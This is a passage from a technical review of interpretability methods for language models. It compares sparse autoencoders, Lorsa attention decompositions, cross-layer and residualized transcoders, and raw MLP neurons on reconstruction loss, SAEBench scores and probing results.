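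Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, freeze the SAE and add a small low-rank matrix to each language model weight matrix they adapt. They train only these additions, to bring the patched model's predictions back to the original's. Training on 15 million tokens closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap on the Gemma Scope SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, the method was 3 to 20 times faster than end-to-end training at reaching the same loss. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the loss reduction from adapting all later layers.

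This method leaves the dictionary unchanged but improves results about as much as finetuning the SAE does. Karvonen also found that the gains from different methods overlap. A small linear map or MLP placed after the SAE gave about 60% of the benefit of finetuning, but added little once the SAE had been finetuned. A rank-2 update to the SAE's own weights gave more than half of that benefit. Much of an ordinary SAE's excess loss therefore seems to come from a simple error that many methods can correct, rather than from missing features.

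SAEBench scores support this reading, because they did not improve consistently along with the loss. Karvonen finetuned existing SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 15 million tokens and also scored his end-to-end SAEs:

- Finetuned ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR and TPP.
- Finetuned TopK SAEs changed less. They improved on SCR and TPP and got worse on RAVEL and unlearning.
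- End-to-end SAEs scored notably lower than ordinary ones on RAVEL, absorption, SCR and TPP, at a similar loss.

Chanin's audit gives good reason to ignore SCR and TPP. Without those two metrics, the ReLU SAEs still improve, while the finetuned TopK SAEs and the end-to-end SAEs get worse on RAVEL. The ReLU SAEs' improvement may come from correcting shrinkage, which TopK SAEs don't have.

Chen and colleagues scored one TopK SAE before and after adapting the whole model to it. SCR and TPP rose. Single-latent probing also rose, from 0.732 to 0.760, but that change is within the evaluation noise that Chanin measured. Detection (0.832 to 0.830) and absorption (0.205 to 0.210) barely changed.

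The lower loss is useful in itself. Researchers who trace circuits through SAEs have to treat reconstruction error as a separate, unexplained component, which is often among the most important. Errors also build up when several SAEs are inserted in the model at once. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. But any circuit traced after adaptation belongs to a slightly altered model.

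But a better downstream loss has not reliably brought better latents. Karvonen suggests that the end-to-end SAEs may have scored poorly because training on whole texts prevents shuffling, so each batch contains related tokens. This explanation is unconvincing because the ordinary SAEs in that comparison saw the same data in the same unshuffled order. Finetuning with larger batches also made no significant difference.

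He also raises the possibility that end-to-end latents are more faithful to the model but harder to detect with current metrics. That could explain the absorption scores, since the absorption metric relies on concepts chosen by people. It explains the low RAVEL scores less well, because RAVEL tests how editing latents changes the model's predictions, which should favour an SAE trained on those predictions.

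## Methods that use attention or several layers at once

Most of the methods compared so far describe one layer at one token position. They leave out how attention moves information between positions and how each layer builds on what earlier layers wrote. Methods that model either process show more directly where an activation came from, and one of them lets researchers replace several layers at once with less damage. These methods have not yet produced latents that are clearly easier to interpret than those of simpler methods.

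### Autoencoders on attention outputs

The purely post hoc way to decompose attention is to train an SAE on what an attention layer produces. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for several language models. At position $t$, head $h$ produces a weighted sum of the values at earlier positions and its own,

$$o^h_t = \sum_{s\le t} A^h_{ts}\, v^h_s ,$$

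where $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention that the head pays to position $s$. They joined the vectors $o^h_t$ from all heads of a layer into one long vector and trained an SAE on it, before the layer's output matrix mixes the heads together. One SAE for the whole layer lets a latent combine the output of several heads. Each decoder direction still has a separate slice for each head, and the lengths of the slices indicate which heads write the latent.

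On GPT-2 Small, they trained an SAE for each of the 12 layers. L0 ranged from 3 to 21, and patching in the SAE's reconstruction recovered 76 to 99% of the loss relative to zeroing the activation. They inspected 30 random latents per layer by hand and judged 80% interpretable on average, with a range of 60 to 97% across layers. The figures for individual layers are rough, because 80% in a sample of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 63 to 91%. On layer 6 of Gemma-2B, L0 was 90, the loss recovered was 75%, and 66% of the latents were interpretable.

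Many of the latents represent induction, the continuation of a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. In a two-layer model, one latent fires when a word reappears that was earlier followed by "board". It missed 68 cases in a million tokens, and in those cases "board" was not the likely next word. Kissane and colleagues knew of no induction latents from SAEs on MLPs and suspected that such latents are specific to attention. They also used the decoder slices to examine all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% perform several unrelated functions.

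Once the SAE is trained, its latents can be traced back to earlier tokens. If $w_{i,h}$ is the part of latent $i$'s encoder that reads head $h$, then position $s$ contributes

$$\sum_h A^h_{ts}\,(w_{i,h}\cdot v^h_s)$$

to the latent's activation at position $t$, before the ReLU. This calculation takes the attention weights as given. It shows which tokens supplied the information, but it doesn't explain why the heads attended to them. When several heads contribute, there is also no single attention pattern to explain.

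### How Low-Rank Sparse Attention works

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, try to solve this problem by changing the decomposition. They hypothesize attention superposition, in which one attention head can perform several unrelated operations and one operation can be spread over several heads. If so, heads are the wrong units of analysis for the same reason that neurons are.

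Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), replaces an attention layer with thousands of very simple heads. It reads the same input as the original layer and learns to predict its output, so it is to attention what a transcoder is to an MLP. At each position $t$, the computation has four steps:

1. Each Lorsa head computes queries and keys as an ordinary head does, and from them an attention pattern $A^h$.
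2. It reads a single number from every position, $w_v^h\cdot x_s$, where an ordinary head in Pythia-160M reads a vector of 64 numbers.
3. It adds up these numbers, weighted by attention, to get its activation $z^h_t=\sum_{s\le t}A^h_{ts}\,(w_v^h\cdot x_s)$.
4. Only the $K$ heads with the largest activations write to the output, each along one fixed direction: $\hat y_t=\sum_{h\in \mathrm{Top}K} z^h_t\, w_o^h$.

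The last step is the same as in a TopK SAE, with $w_o^h$ as the decoder direction, but the activation is computed differently. An SAE latent's activation mixes the attention patterns of up to 12 heads, as the sum over $h$ in the previous formula shows, while a Lorsa head has one pattern and reads one direction.

He and colleagues used about 6,000 Lorsa heads per layer for Pythia-160M, with 64 active at a time, and about 32,000 for Llama-3.1-8B, with 128 active. They trained on 800 million tokens per model. The training loss is the squared error between Lorsa's output and the real layer's output.

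Ideally the queries and keys would also be one-dimensional, but the reconstruction became much worse when they had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. He and colleagues therefore kept the original dimension and saved parameters by letting groups of heads share the same queries and keys. On Pythia-160M, each group has 64 heads, so the 6,000 or so heads have only 96 separate attention patterns. Each group closely resembles one ordinary attention head whose 64 value dimensions switch on and off separately. He and colleagues say this makes it less certain that individual Lorsa heads can be understood on their own.

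Lorsa also learns attention patterns that differ from the model's. When He and colleagues fixed the query and key weights to the original ones, the FVU was 12.4%, compared with 11.3% when Lorsa learned them from a random start. They take this as a sign that Lorsa captures something the original heads don't show individually. But the loss measures only the error in the layer's output, so Lorsa could attend to different tokens from the original heads and still predict the output well.

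### Lorsa against autoencoders

He et al. compared Lorsa with attention-output SAEs of the same size on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M. A Lorsa head has about twice as many parameters as an SAE latent, so the two can't have matched in both number of units and number of parameters.

They scored both methods by simulation. GPT-4o was given eight strongly activating texts to explain, then predicted the activations on four more such texts and four random ones. In a similar test of attribution, GPT-4o predicted how much each earlier token contributed to an activation. Two tests on 12 layers give 24 comparisons, each based on 100 units per method.

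Of the 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six, the SAEs scored significantly higher in three, and 15 showed no significant difference. A 6–3 split could easily arise by chance if neither method were better overall. But chance alone would produce only about one significant result, not nine, so the methods probably differ on particular layers, with Lorsa better on some and the SAEs on others. Small differences may also exist in the other 15 comparisons, because with 100 units per group, the test would miss a true gap of 0.28 standard deviations half the time.

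"Parity", the word He and colleagues use, is therefore a fair summary. It is a slightly better result for Lorsa than it sounds, because Lorsa's reconstruction is generally worse than the SAEs', and a less accurate decomposition could easily have been less interpretable too. He and colleagues attribute the larger error to Lorsa's harder task, since an SAE receives as input the same activations it has to reconstruct. Plain transcoders also often reconstruct MLP outputs less accurately than SAEs do.

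Lorsa and the SAEs also tend to have large errors at the same layers and tokens, and these errors tend to point in related directions. Both leave most of their units inactive. These similarities suggest that part of the error comes from something sparse dictionaries in general can't represent, and that adding the attention computation doesn't fix it.

He et al. also claim that Lorsa is better than SAEs for discovering circuits, especially when several heads compute something together. They support this with examples but do not score the two methods against each other. In Pythia-160M, they found a Lorsa head for induction of the word "you" whose output comes almost equally from two of the original heads. Lorsa should help in cases like this because it gives one attention pattern to examine instead of two.

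In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found Lorsa heads that fetch the numbers in a sum. For "36+62=", one head responds if the first number is between 27 and 43, another if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and a third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three more heads do the same for the second number. Lorsa heads can therefore be specific, but SAEs seem to capture the pattern too, because He and colleagues also found SAE latents that use strikingly similar rules.

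It is also unclear how often heads share a computation. He and colleagues say in the main text that about 25% of Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads. In the more detailed count in their appendix, about half need at least two original heads to account for 90% of their output. If the appendix is right, attributing an attention unit to a single head would be wrong about half the time.

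They also replaced all the attention layers of a two-layer transformer with Lorsa and all its MLPs with transcoders. They traced the model's induction circuit but found little else of interest, which they attributed to the model's limited abilities. In the larger models, they failed to find Lorsa heads that work together through their queries and keys, as the heads in an induction circuit do, which is a notable gap because the method is mainly meant for finding circuits.

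### Cross-layer transcoders

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends transcoders through depth instead of across positions. It predicts the MLP output of layer $j$ from the latents $z_i$ of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat y_j=\sum_{i\le j} W^{i\to j} z_i .$$

Setting every decoder matrix $W^{i\to j}$ with $i<j$ to zero turns a cross-layer transcoder into a set of per-layer transcoders, so comparing the two isolates the effect of writing to later layers fairly well.

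CLTs come from work on language models, where researchers use them in place of the MLPs to trace how early latents influence later computation. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) compares CLTs with per-layer transcoders on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. One extra token collects information about the whole image.

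Chatzoudis and colleagues used CLIP models, which represent images and text in the same space. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the class name whose text vector is closest to the image's vector, without training on those classes. They measured how much of this zero-shot accuracy remains when transcoders replace the MLPs. Replacing many layers is much harder than replacing one.

### Why errors compound

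Suppose the first replaced layer makes a small error. The next layer receives a slightly wrong input, responds to it, and adds an error of its own. If $\delta_\ell$ is the total error in the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then for small errors

$$\delta_\ell \approx J_\ell\,\delta_{\ell-1}+e_\ell ,$$

where $J_\ell$ is the matrix of derivatives of layer $\ell$, including its residual connection, and $e_\ell$ is the new error from the replacement. After the last layer, the total is

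$$\delta_L \approx \sum_{\ell} J_L J_{L-1}\cdots J_{\ell+1}\, e_\ell .$$

The result depends on whether later layers amplify an error and whether errors from different layers point the same way. If 12 layers each add an error of length 1, and the errors are perpendicular and pass through later layers unchanged, their sum has length $\sqrt{12}\approx 3.5$. If the errors are still perpendicular but each layer lengthens the incoming error by 10%, the sum has length about 6.5. If the errors all point in the same direction and are not amplified, the sum has length 12.

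The error $e_\ell$ itself also grows when replacements are chained. Researchers usually train each replacement on activations from the untouched model, but in a chain it receives inputs that earlier replacements have distorted, so its encoder may activate the wrong latents. With TopK, a small change in the input can abruptly push one latent out of the top $K$ and bring in another. The error measured on clean activations therefore tends to underestimate the error in a full replacement model.

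A CLT could help here because later outputs can draw directly on early latents, which it computes before much error has built up. But it could also hurt, because a wrong latent in an early layer also writes to the MLP outputs of all later layers, whereas a per-layer transcoder's latent writes to only one layer's MLP output.

### The two kinds of transcoder perform alike

Chatzoudis and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders and a CLT on clean activations from the 12-layer CLIP ViT-B/32, using TopK with 128 active latents per layer. They then replaced the MLPs in sequence, so that each replaced layer fed the next. Each pair in the table gives the percent accuracy with per-layer transcoders, then with the CLT. In the last column, the replacement applies only to the token that summarises the image.

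| Dataset | Original model | Last 5 layers | Last 9 layers | All 12 layers | All 12, summary token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.10 / 62.08 | 56.16 / 54.84 | 53.89 / 51.12 | 61.40 / 61.74 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 42.96 / 43.10 | 41.14 / 41.34 | 39.54 / 39.12 | 43.22 / 43.36 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.02 / 80.44 | 76.54 / 75.36 | 70.10 / 68.90 | 80.46 / 80.86 |

Chatzoudis and colleagues say the differences between the methods are small. The CLT is slightly ahead on all three datasets when only the last five layers change, and slightly behind on all three when every layer does. This could be because early mistakes spread more widely in a CLT, but with one result per setting, it could also be an accident of training.

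The CLT's extra decoders don't clearly improve its accuracy, even though its prediction for the last layer can use up to 1,536 active latents instead of 128.

The effect of compounding is much larger than the difference between the methods. On clean CIFAR-100 activations, the CLT explains about 91% of the variance on average across layers, but accuracy still falls by more than 10 points in the full replacement. Replacing the summary token alone causes almost no loss, even across all 12 layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that this token draws on many layers and so depends less on any one of them. The loss may be small simply because the MLPs still process every patch exactly, so the summary token keeps receiving nearly correct information through attention.

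The base model and the sparsity mechanism also matter more than the cross-layer connections. When CLTs replaced all layers of ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, ImageNet-100 accuracy fell from 84.3% to 83.1% with JumpReLU, 80.9% with TopK, and 70.8% with a TopK variant that also allows negative activations.

The absolute accuracy figures are harder to trust because the tests, according to the paper, used "the same test splits used for training CLTs". Taken literally, this means the CLTs were trained on the test images. The wording may be a slip. If it is accurate, it weakens the claim that replacement preserves accuracy more than it weakens the comparison between the two kinds of transcoder.

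### What the cross-layer connections show

The real difference is in attribution. A CLT writes each MLP output as a sum of contributions $c_{i\to j}=W^{i\to j}z_i$, one per source layer. Chatzoudis and colleagues score each source by the fraction of the reconstruction that it accounts for,

$$\frac{c_{i\to j}\cdot \hat y_j}{\|\hat y_j\|^2} ,$$

averaged over tokens and images. The scores for one target layer add up to 1, and a negative score means that a source works against the total. For patches, most of the credit goes to the layer itself. For the summary token, it is spread over many earlier layers. Per-layer transcoders can't provide such scores directly, because each one builds its output from a single layer's latents.

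Chatzoudis and colleagues checked the scores by removing contributions from the reconstruction of the last MLP and measuring accuracy again. On ImageNet-100, removing the highest-scoring source reduced accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four sources left it at 80.6%. The results on the other datasets are weaker. On CIFAR-100, keeping the top four gave 60.0%, barely better than the 59.7% from removing the top one, and on COCO neither change moved accuracy by more than 0.3 points. Also removing a randomly chosen source, for comparison, would have made the test more informative.

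The test also checks only the CLT's own arithmetic. The real MLP in the last layer reads only the residual stream at that layer. If a CLT predicts its output from latents in layer 2, it may have found information that the intermediate layers pass along unchanged, or it may have skipped several steps of computation and predicted their result. In the second case, the attribution is correct for the CLT but not for the model. Removing contributions from the CLT's reconstruction can't distinguish these cases. That would require intervening on layer 2 of the original model and checking whether the last MLP responds as the CLT predicts.

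### Residualized autoencoders

*ReSAE* uses depth in a simpler way. Its residualized SAEs encode only what a linear regression from an earlier selected layer misses:

$$r_{m+1}=h_{m+1}-(A_m h_m+c_m),\qquad \hat h_{m+1}=A_m\hat h_m+c_m+\hat r_{m+1}.$$

The matrix $A_m$ and the vector $c_m$ come from 500,000 tokens and stay fixed while the SAEs train. The reconstruction at one layer builds on the reconstruction at the previous selected layer. For the third selected layer, this gives

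$$\hat h_3=\hat r_3+A_2\hat r_2+A_2A_1\hat h_1+\text{constant},$$

so latents from the first layer also write to the second and third. The method therefore resembles a CLT for the residual stream, except that regression fixes how early latents reach later layers.

The experiments compare residualized SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. Each has 65,536 latents per layer and was trained on 500 million tokens. On Pythia-1.4B, with four selected layers and $k$ (the average number of active latents per layer) between 40 and 320, the residualized SAEs explain a smaller fraction of the variance at every $k$ (0.78 to 0.86, compared with 0.82 to 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs). But when each SAE encodes clean activations and its reconstructions replace the activations at all four layers, the residualized SAEs damage the model's predictions less at every $k$. At $k=320$, the loss with the residualized SAEs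 is 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the original model.

*ReSAE* concludes that residualized SAEs preserve what the model uses, even though they preserve less variance. The clean-input test is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Each replacement overwrites the residual stream, which is the only input to later layers. If the code overwrites every position, the loss depends only on the reconstruction at the last of the four layers. An ordinary SAE builds that reconstruction from about $k$ latents, while the residualized version uses about $4k$ latents from all four layers, plus three dense matrices. Some of its advantage may come from these extra latents and matrices.

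The sequential test, in which each SAE encodes whatever the earlier replacements produced, is a better test of multi-layer use. On Pythia-1.4B, the ordinary SAEs did better in this test at the lowest values of $k$, but the residualized SAEs did better at 160 and 320. On Gemma-2-9B, tested only at $k=160$, the residualized SAEs increased the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 over three choices of layers, roughly half the increase of 1.59 to 2.37 from the ordinary SAEs. The residualized SAEs' increases were still more than ten times the 0.03 to 0.06 they caused with clean inputs.

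The regression helps here because it removes some of the inherited error before encoding. Suppose the previous reconstruction was off by $\delta$. If the layers in between carry this error forward roughly as the regression predicts, the next selected layer receives $h_{m+1}+A_m\delta$. The code then subtracts a prediction based on the faulty reconstruction:

$$h_{m+1}+A_m\delta-\bigl(A_m(h_m+\delta)+c_m\bigr)=r_{m+1}.$$

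The SAE thus gets nearly the input it was trained on. The error remains in the residual stream, because the code adds the faulty prediction back afterwards, but it no longer makes the encoder activate the wrong latents. An ordinary SAE has to encode the full distorted activation and pass it through a new bottleneck at each selected layer.

According to *ReSAE*, residualized SAEs lose too much at the start of the chain when $k$ is low and the codes are very sparse, because the regression can't restore anything that an earlier SAE failed to encode.

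*ReSAE* also compares the damage from replacing all four layers at once to the sum of the damage from replacing each alone. For ordinary SAEs, the combined damage was much smaller than the sum, particularly at low $k$, so compounding errors don't always add up to more than their separate effects. For residualized SAEs, the two were close from $k=80$ upward. This makes their combined effect easier to predict, but doesn't by itself show that they are better replacements.

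The evidence on the latents themselves is mildly positive. The decoder directions overlap less, and five-latent probing on Pythia-1.4B improved from 0.849 to 0.879 at $k=40$, though the gap had almost closed by $k=320$. On Gemma-2-9B, single-latent probing rose from 0.786 to 0.840 and five-latent probing from 0.865 to 0.901. Differences between training runs could produce gaps of this size, but both models improved. The residualized SAEs mostly score better on TPP and the ordinary ones on SCR, but these results mean little because both metrics did badly in Chanin's audit.

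*ReSAE* argues that crosscoders, which share one set of latents between layers, waste capacity on information carried forward from earlier layers, just as separately trained SAEs do. Its experiments do not include a crosscoder, so they do not test this claim. They also lack an ordinary SAE with a larger $k$ at later layers, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the regression and how much from using more latents.

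## Comparisons with the model's own neurons and weights

The comparisons so far are between trained decompositions. A stricter test compares them with the model's own neurons. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions (plus a fixed bias in some models), so the neurons already form a dictionary that needs no training and has no reconstruction error. SAEs and transcoders lose this exactness, but their latents should be much easier to interpret than neurons if superposition makes single neurons respond to unrelated things.

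Neurons score close to SAEs and transcoders on several standard measures, and in the later layers of many models about half of a transcoder's activity comes from latents that nearly copy single neurons. Trained latents are clearly better than neurons at representing rare, specific patterns such as pairs of words.

### Neurons on SAEBench

Ye and colleagues treat an MLP as a key-value memory. A neuron's input direction is the key, and its output direction is the value it adds when the input matches the key. They ran SAEBench on five models with neurons in place of latents, once with all neurons and once with only the ten largest activations per token. The table gives results for a middle layer in two of the models.

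| Model and method | Variance explained | Automated interpretability | Sparse probing | Absorption (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B: SAE | 0.70 | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 2 2B: transcoder | 0.64 | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 |
| Gemma 2 2B: all neurons | 1 | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 2 2B: ten neurons | 0.16 | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 2 2B: random weights | 1 | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 |
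| Llama 3.1 8B: SAE | 0.59 | 0.817 | 0.879 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: all neurons | 1 | 0.751 | 0.876 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: ten neurons | 0.24 | 0.807 | 0.832 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: random weights | 1 | 0.656 | 0.837 | 0.002 |

On both models, the ten-neuron version is about as easy to explain as the SAE; the difference of 0.010 is within evaluation noise. The full set of neurons scores slightly lower than the SAE on probing at these two layers, although Ye and colleagues describe its scores as comparable or slightly better. They conclude that trained dictionaries offer a very limited advantage.

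But the neurons' two good results come from different versions. The version that uses all neurons scores well below the SAE on interpretability, and the ten-neuron version scores lower on probing than a model with random weights. The SAEs do well on both measures.

The neurons' absorption scores look perfect, but a random model also scores close to zero. Presumably a unit that never tracked a word's first letter can't have gaps that other units fill, so a low score is not very informative here.

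In the blind rating of 50 units per method, the rater could interpret 14 neurons from the full version and 18 from the ten-neuron version, compared with 15 SAE latents and 27 transcoder latents. Each method had 8 to 11 units that track a broader concept.

Ye and colleagues also compared the output directions of neurons and transcoder latents. Only 527 of the 9,216 neurons had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent, and 66% of the transcoder's 16,384 latents didn't exceed 0.3 with any neuron. The neurons with a close match were easier to interpret. The raters understood 23 of 50 matched units but only 9 of 50 unmatched neurons. The unmatched latents could be simpler parts of the MLP's neurons or artifacts of the transcoder, and we can't tell which from this analysis.

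### Active neurons as a narrow transcoder

Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski examine that question in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, and they use a better neuron baseline. Most current models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two projections of the input:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w_{\text{gate},i}\cdot x, \qquad u_i = w_{\text{up},i}\cdot x .$$

At first sight such a neuron has two input directions. But strong activations nearly always have a large positive $g_i$, where $\sigma(g_i)\approx g_i$, and then

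$$a_i \approx g_i u_i = \tfrac14\left[(g_i+u_i)^2-(g_i-u_i)^2\right].$$

A strongly positive activation therefore needs an input that points along $w_{\text{gate},i}+w_{\text{up},i}$, and a strongly negative one needs an input along $w_{\text{gate},i}-w_{\text{up},i}$. Splitting the neuron by sign gives two units, each with one input direction. The positive unit adds the neuron's output direction $v_i$, and the negative unit subtracts it.

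The last step is to keep only the $k$ strongest neurons for each token:

$$\hat y = \sum_{i\in \mathrm{TopK}} a_i v_i .$$

This has the form of a narrow TopK transcoder. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and so 20,480 units, while Google's public transcoder for that layer has 262,144 latents.

Without training, this narrow transcoder does badly. On Gemma 3 4B, its FVU is above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. The likely cause is a normalisation step that this model applies after the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one dense matrix per layer to correct the summed output. With this correction, replacing the MLPs with their strongest neurons changed the model's predictions less, measured by KL divergence, than replacing them with transcoders, and the same happened on the other models they tested. The neurons' FVU was still higher than the transcoders'.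 Adding a linear path from the MLP's input, as in a skip transcoder, lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence. (The main text has the neurons still behind on FVU after this change, while the appendix has them ahead.)

They infer that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. That may be right, but the comparison is uneven because they trained the correction partly on KL divergence and describe no such training for the transcoders. This could matter because in Karvonen's experiments a small linear map after an SAE gave much of the benefit of finetuning. Training the same corrective matrix for the transcoders would show how much of the neurons' lead comes from the neurons rather than the correction. On the replacement score, a measure of completeness from circuit tracing, Google's JumpReLU transcoders did better than the sparse neurons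 at matched L0, but TopK transcoders did not.

The neurons' interpretability depends on how strongly they fire. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which unit a new excerpt activated. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. This fits the results on SAEBench, where keeping only ten neurons per token made the neurons easier to explain.

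### Probing favours neurons until the task is a word pair

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared neurons with transcoders on the 113 probing tasks that Chanin's audit had found fairly reliable. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With one unit per probe, neurons had a higher average AUC than transcoders on all eight models, by between 0.011 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.071 (Gemma 2 2B). In a more detailed table, neurons also scored higher with 4 and 16 units, but by less.

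This result is less impressive because the neurons may have been dense. The main text describes them as sparse, but the table describes them as dense, and the description of the method mentions no top-k step. If they were dense, the probes could use thousands of weak activations that a transcoder sets to zero. Ye and colleagues found that keeping only ten neurons lowered the probing score by 0.059 on Gemma 2 2B.

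The largest gap also comes from a public skip transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. Ye and colleagues tested Google's own transcoder for the same model and found it more accurate than the neurons, 0.854 to 0.827. They measured accuracy at one layer, while Shabalin and Piotrowski used the best layer for each task. That difference could explain the reversal, but so could the quality of the particular transcoder.

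The tasks that transcoders won consistently involved detecting bigrams, pairs of neighbouring words such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built 1,500 more tasks of this kind. The negative examples contain only one of the two words, so a unit that detects only "security" will fail. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and the best transcoder latent had 0.96 to 0.99.

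They then looked at the text that activates each chosen unit most strongly. This text contained the word pair in 75.6% of cases for the transcoder, but almost never for neurons (0.0% to one decimal place). Yet probes using eight neurons had an AUC of about 0.98 or higher, so a probe can detect a word pair almost perfectly from neurons that do not individually represent it. The neurons' good results on the other 113 tasks may likewise not show that individual neurons represent what is being tested.

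The transcoder's success also depends on its type. On Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder matched the word pair in 21.7% of cases and an ordinary TopK transcoder in 2.6%, although their AUC was about the same. The neurons of a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs and uses only a few for each token, reached 20.1%. Capturing rare patterns seems to require many narrowly active units, and a transcoder is one way to get them.

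### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the weights of transcoder latents with those of neurons and found a distinct group of latents that nearly match individual neurons. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder have cosine similarities above a threshold, usually 0.7, with the input and output directions, respectively, of the same neuron. In 2,560 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a match on both sides is very unlikely to be an accident.

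Shabalin and Piotrowski checked 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the second half of the layers, neuron features made up 4–31% of the latents but 14–59% of all activations, because they fire much more often than other latents. The paper's claim that neuron features account for over half of all activations in late layers is true for 7 of the 13 transcoders by this count. Their share of activations is usually lower in early layers.

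At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, features that copy a neuron behave like it but typically fire about a third as often, mostly when the neuron is strongly active. In TopK transcoders trained on that layer, the share of neurons with at least one latent matching their output direction rose from 78% with 32,000 latents to 93% with 256,000, then stopped rising.

SAEs trained on the same MLP's output also contain neuron directions. By a looser criterion, 4.4% of the latents in one such SAE matched a neuron, and these latents accounted for about 19% of its activations. Because the SAE never receives the MLP's input, it can recover only a neuron's output direction, while a transcoder can also recover the input direction.

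### The latents that do not match a neuron

If the remaining latents represented real combinations of neurons, they should still reflect what the MLP computes. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with the Jacobian, the derivatives of the MLP's output with respect to its input. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term per active latent, so they could compare each group of latents with the MLP separately. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and all the other latents together scored 0.05. In late layers, keeping the same number of real neurons gave a cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoder's.

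The test favours neurons because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a latent that copies a neuron must match part of the Jacobian. But latents that represented real combinations of neurons should also match part of it, so the 0.05 is evidence against the latents representing such combinations.

The evidence from retraining is less clear. When TopK transcoders with 32,000 latents were retrained with only the random seed changed, 9,800 latents reappeared, and 78% of these were neuron features. With a million latents, 22,000 reappeared, and 48% of these were neuron features. A thirtyfold increase in size produced little more than twice as many stable latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that most of what transcoders learn reliably is neurons.

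That conclusion depends on the sparsity mechanism. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 reappeared and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four fifths of the stable latents matched no neuron. Most of the 13 public transcoders also use JumpReLU, so the finding about stability may not hold for them.

The evidence from initialisation is similarly limited. In TopK transcoders, the encoders of neuron features were unrelated to their random starting directions after training, while the encoders of other latents kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most latents that were still firing had moved far from initialisation, whether or not they matched a neuron. The TopK runs used only about 500 million tokens, so some latents may not have finished training.

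Shabalin and Piotrowski also initialized the transcoder's encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones. The transcoder then reached the same loss faster and had fewer dead latents. The share of latents whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The loss evidently does little to determine these directions, since a latent can stay near its starting direction and still help with reconstruction.

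A decomposition can also miss real units. In one experiment, a gated MLP trained to imitate another of the same form and width explained 97.7% of the variance but recovered only 73% of the neurons.

A test on arithmetic makes it harder to dismiss the latents that match neurons less closely. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and zeroing them cuts accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that write to the same small subspace. Subtracting all 87 reduced accuracy to 31%, while subtracting only the 63 that closely match neurons reduced it to 75%. Subtracting the other 24 on their own had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat them as artefacts of training. But the difference between 75% and 31% suggests that these 24 matter in combination with the other 63.

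In another example, a transcoder does seem to clarify what the neurons do. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons are active in layer 22. One also responds to "transparent", one to colours in general, and one to words that sound like "red" or "ted". A TopK transcoder has latents that fire strongly only on "red". The output direction of one of these latents has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. A useful dictionary should find latents like these, but this is one hand-picked case.

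### Why transcoders score well

These results suggest a partial explanation for the transcoders' good interpretability scores. A neuron is easy to interpret when it fires strongly but confusing when it fires weakly. A transcoder latent can copy the neuron's directions without firing on most of the inputs that activate the neuron weakly, which makes it a cleaner version of the neuron. In later layers, such copies could account for much of a transcoder's activity.

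It would also give transcoders an advantage over SAEs that has little to do with resolving superposition, because training a transcoder to predict an MLP's output from its input pushes it towards the input directions that the MLP uses. Scoring neuron features separately from the other latents would show how much they contribute to the interpretability gap that Paulo and colleagues measured. The explanation fits early layers less well, since copies are rarer there and the word-pair latents match no single neuron.

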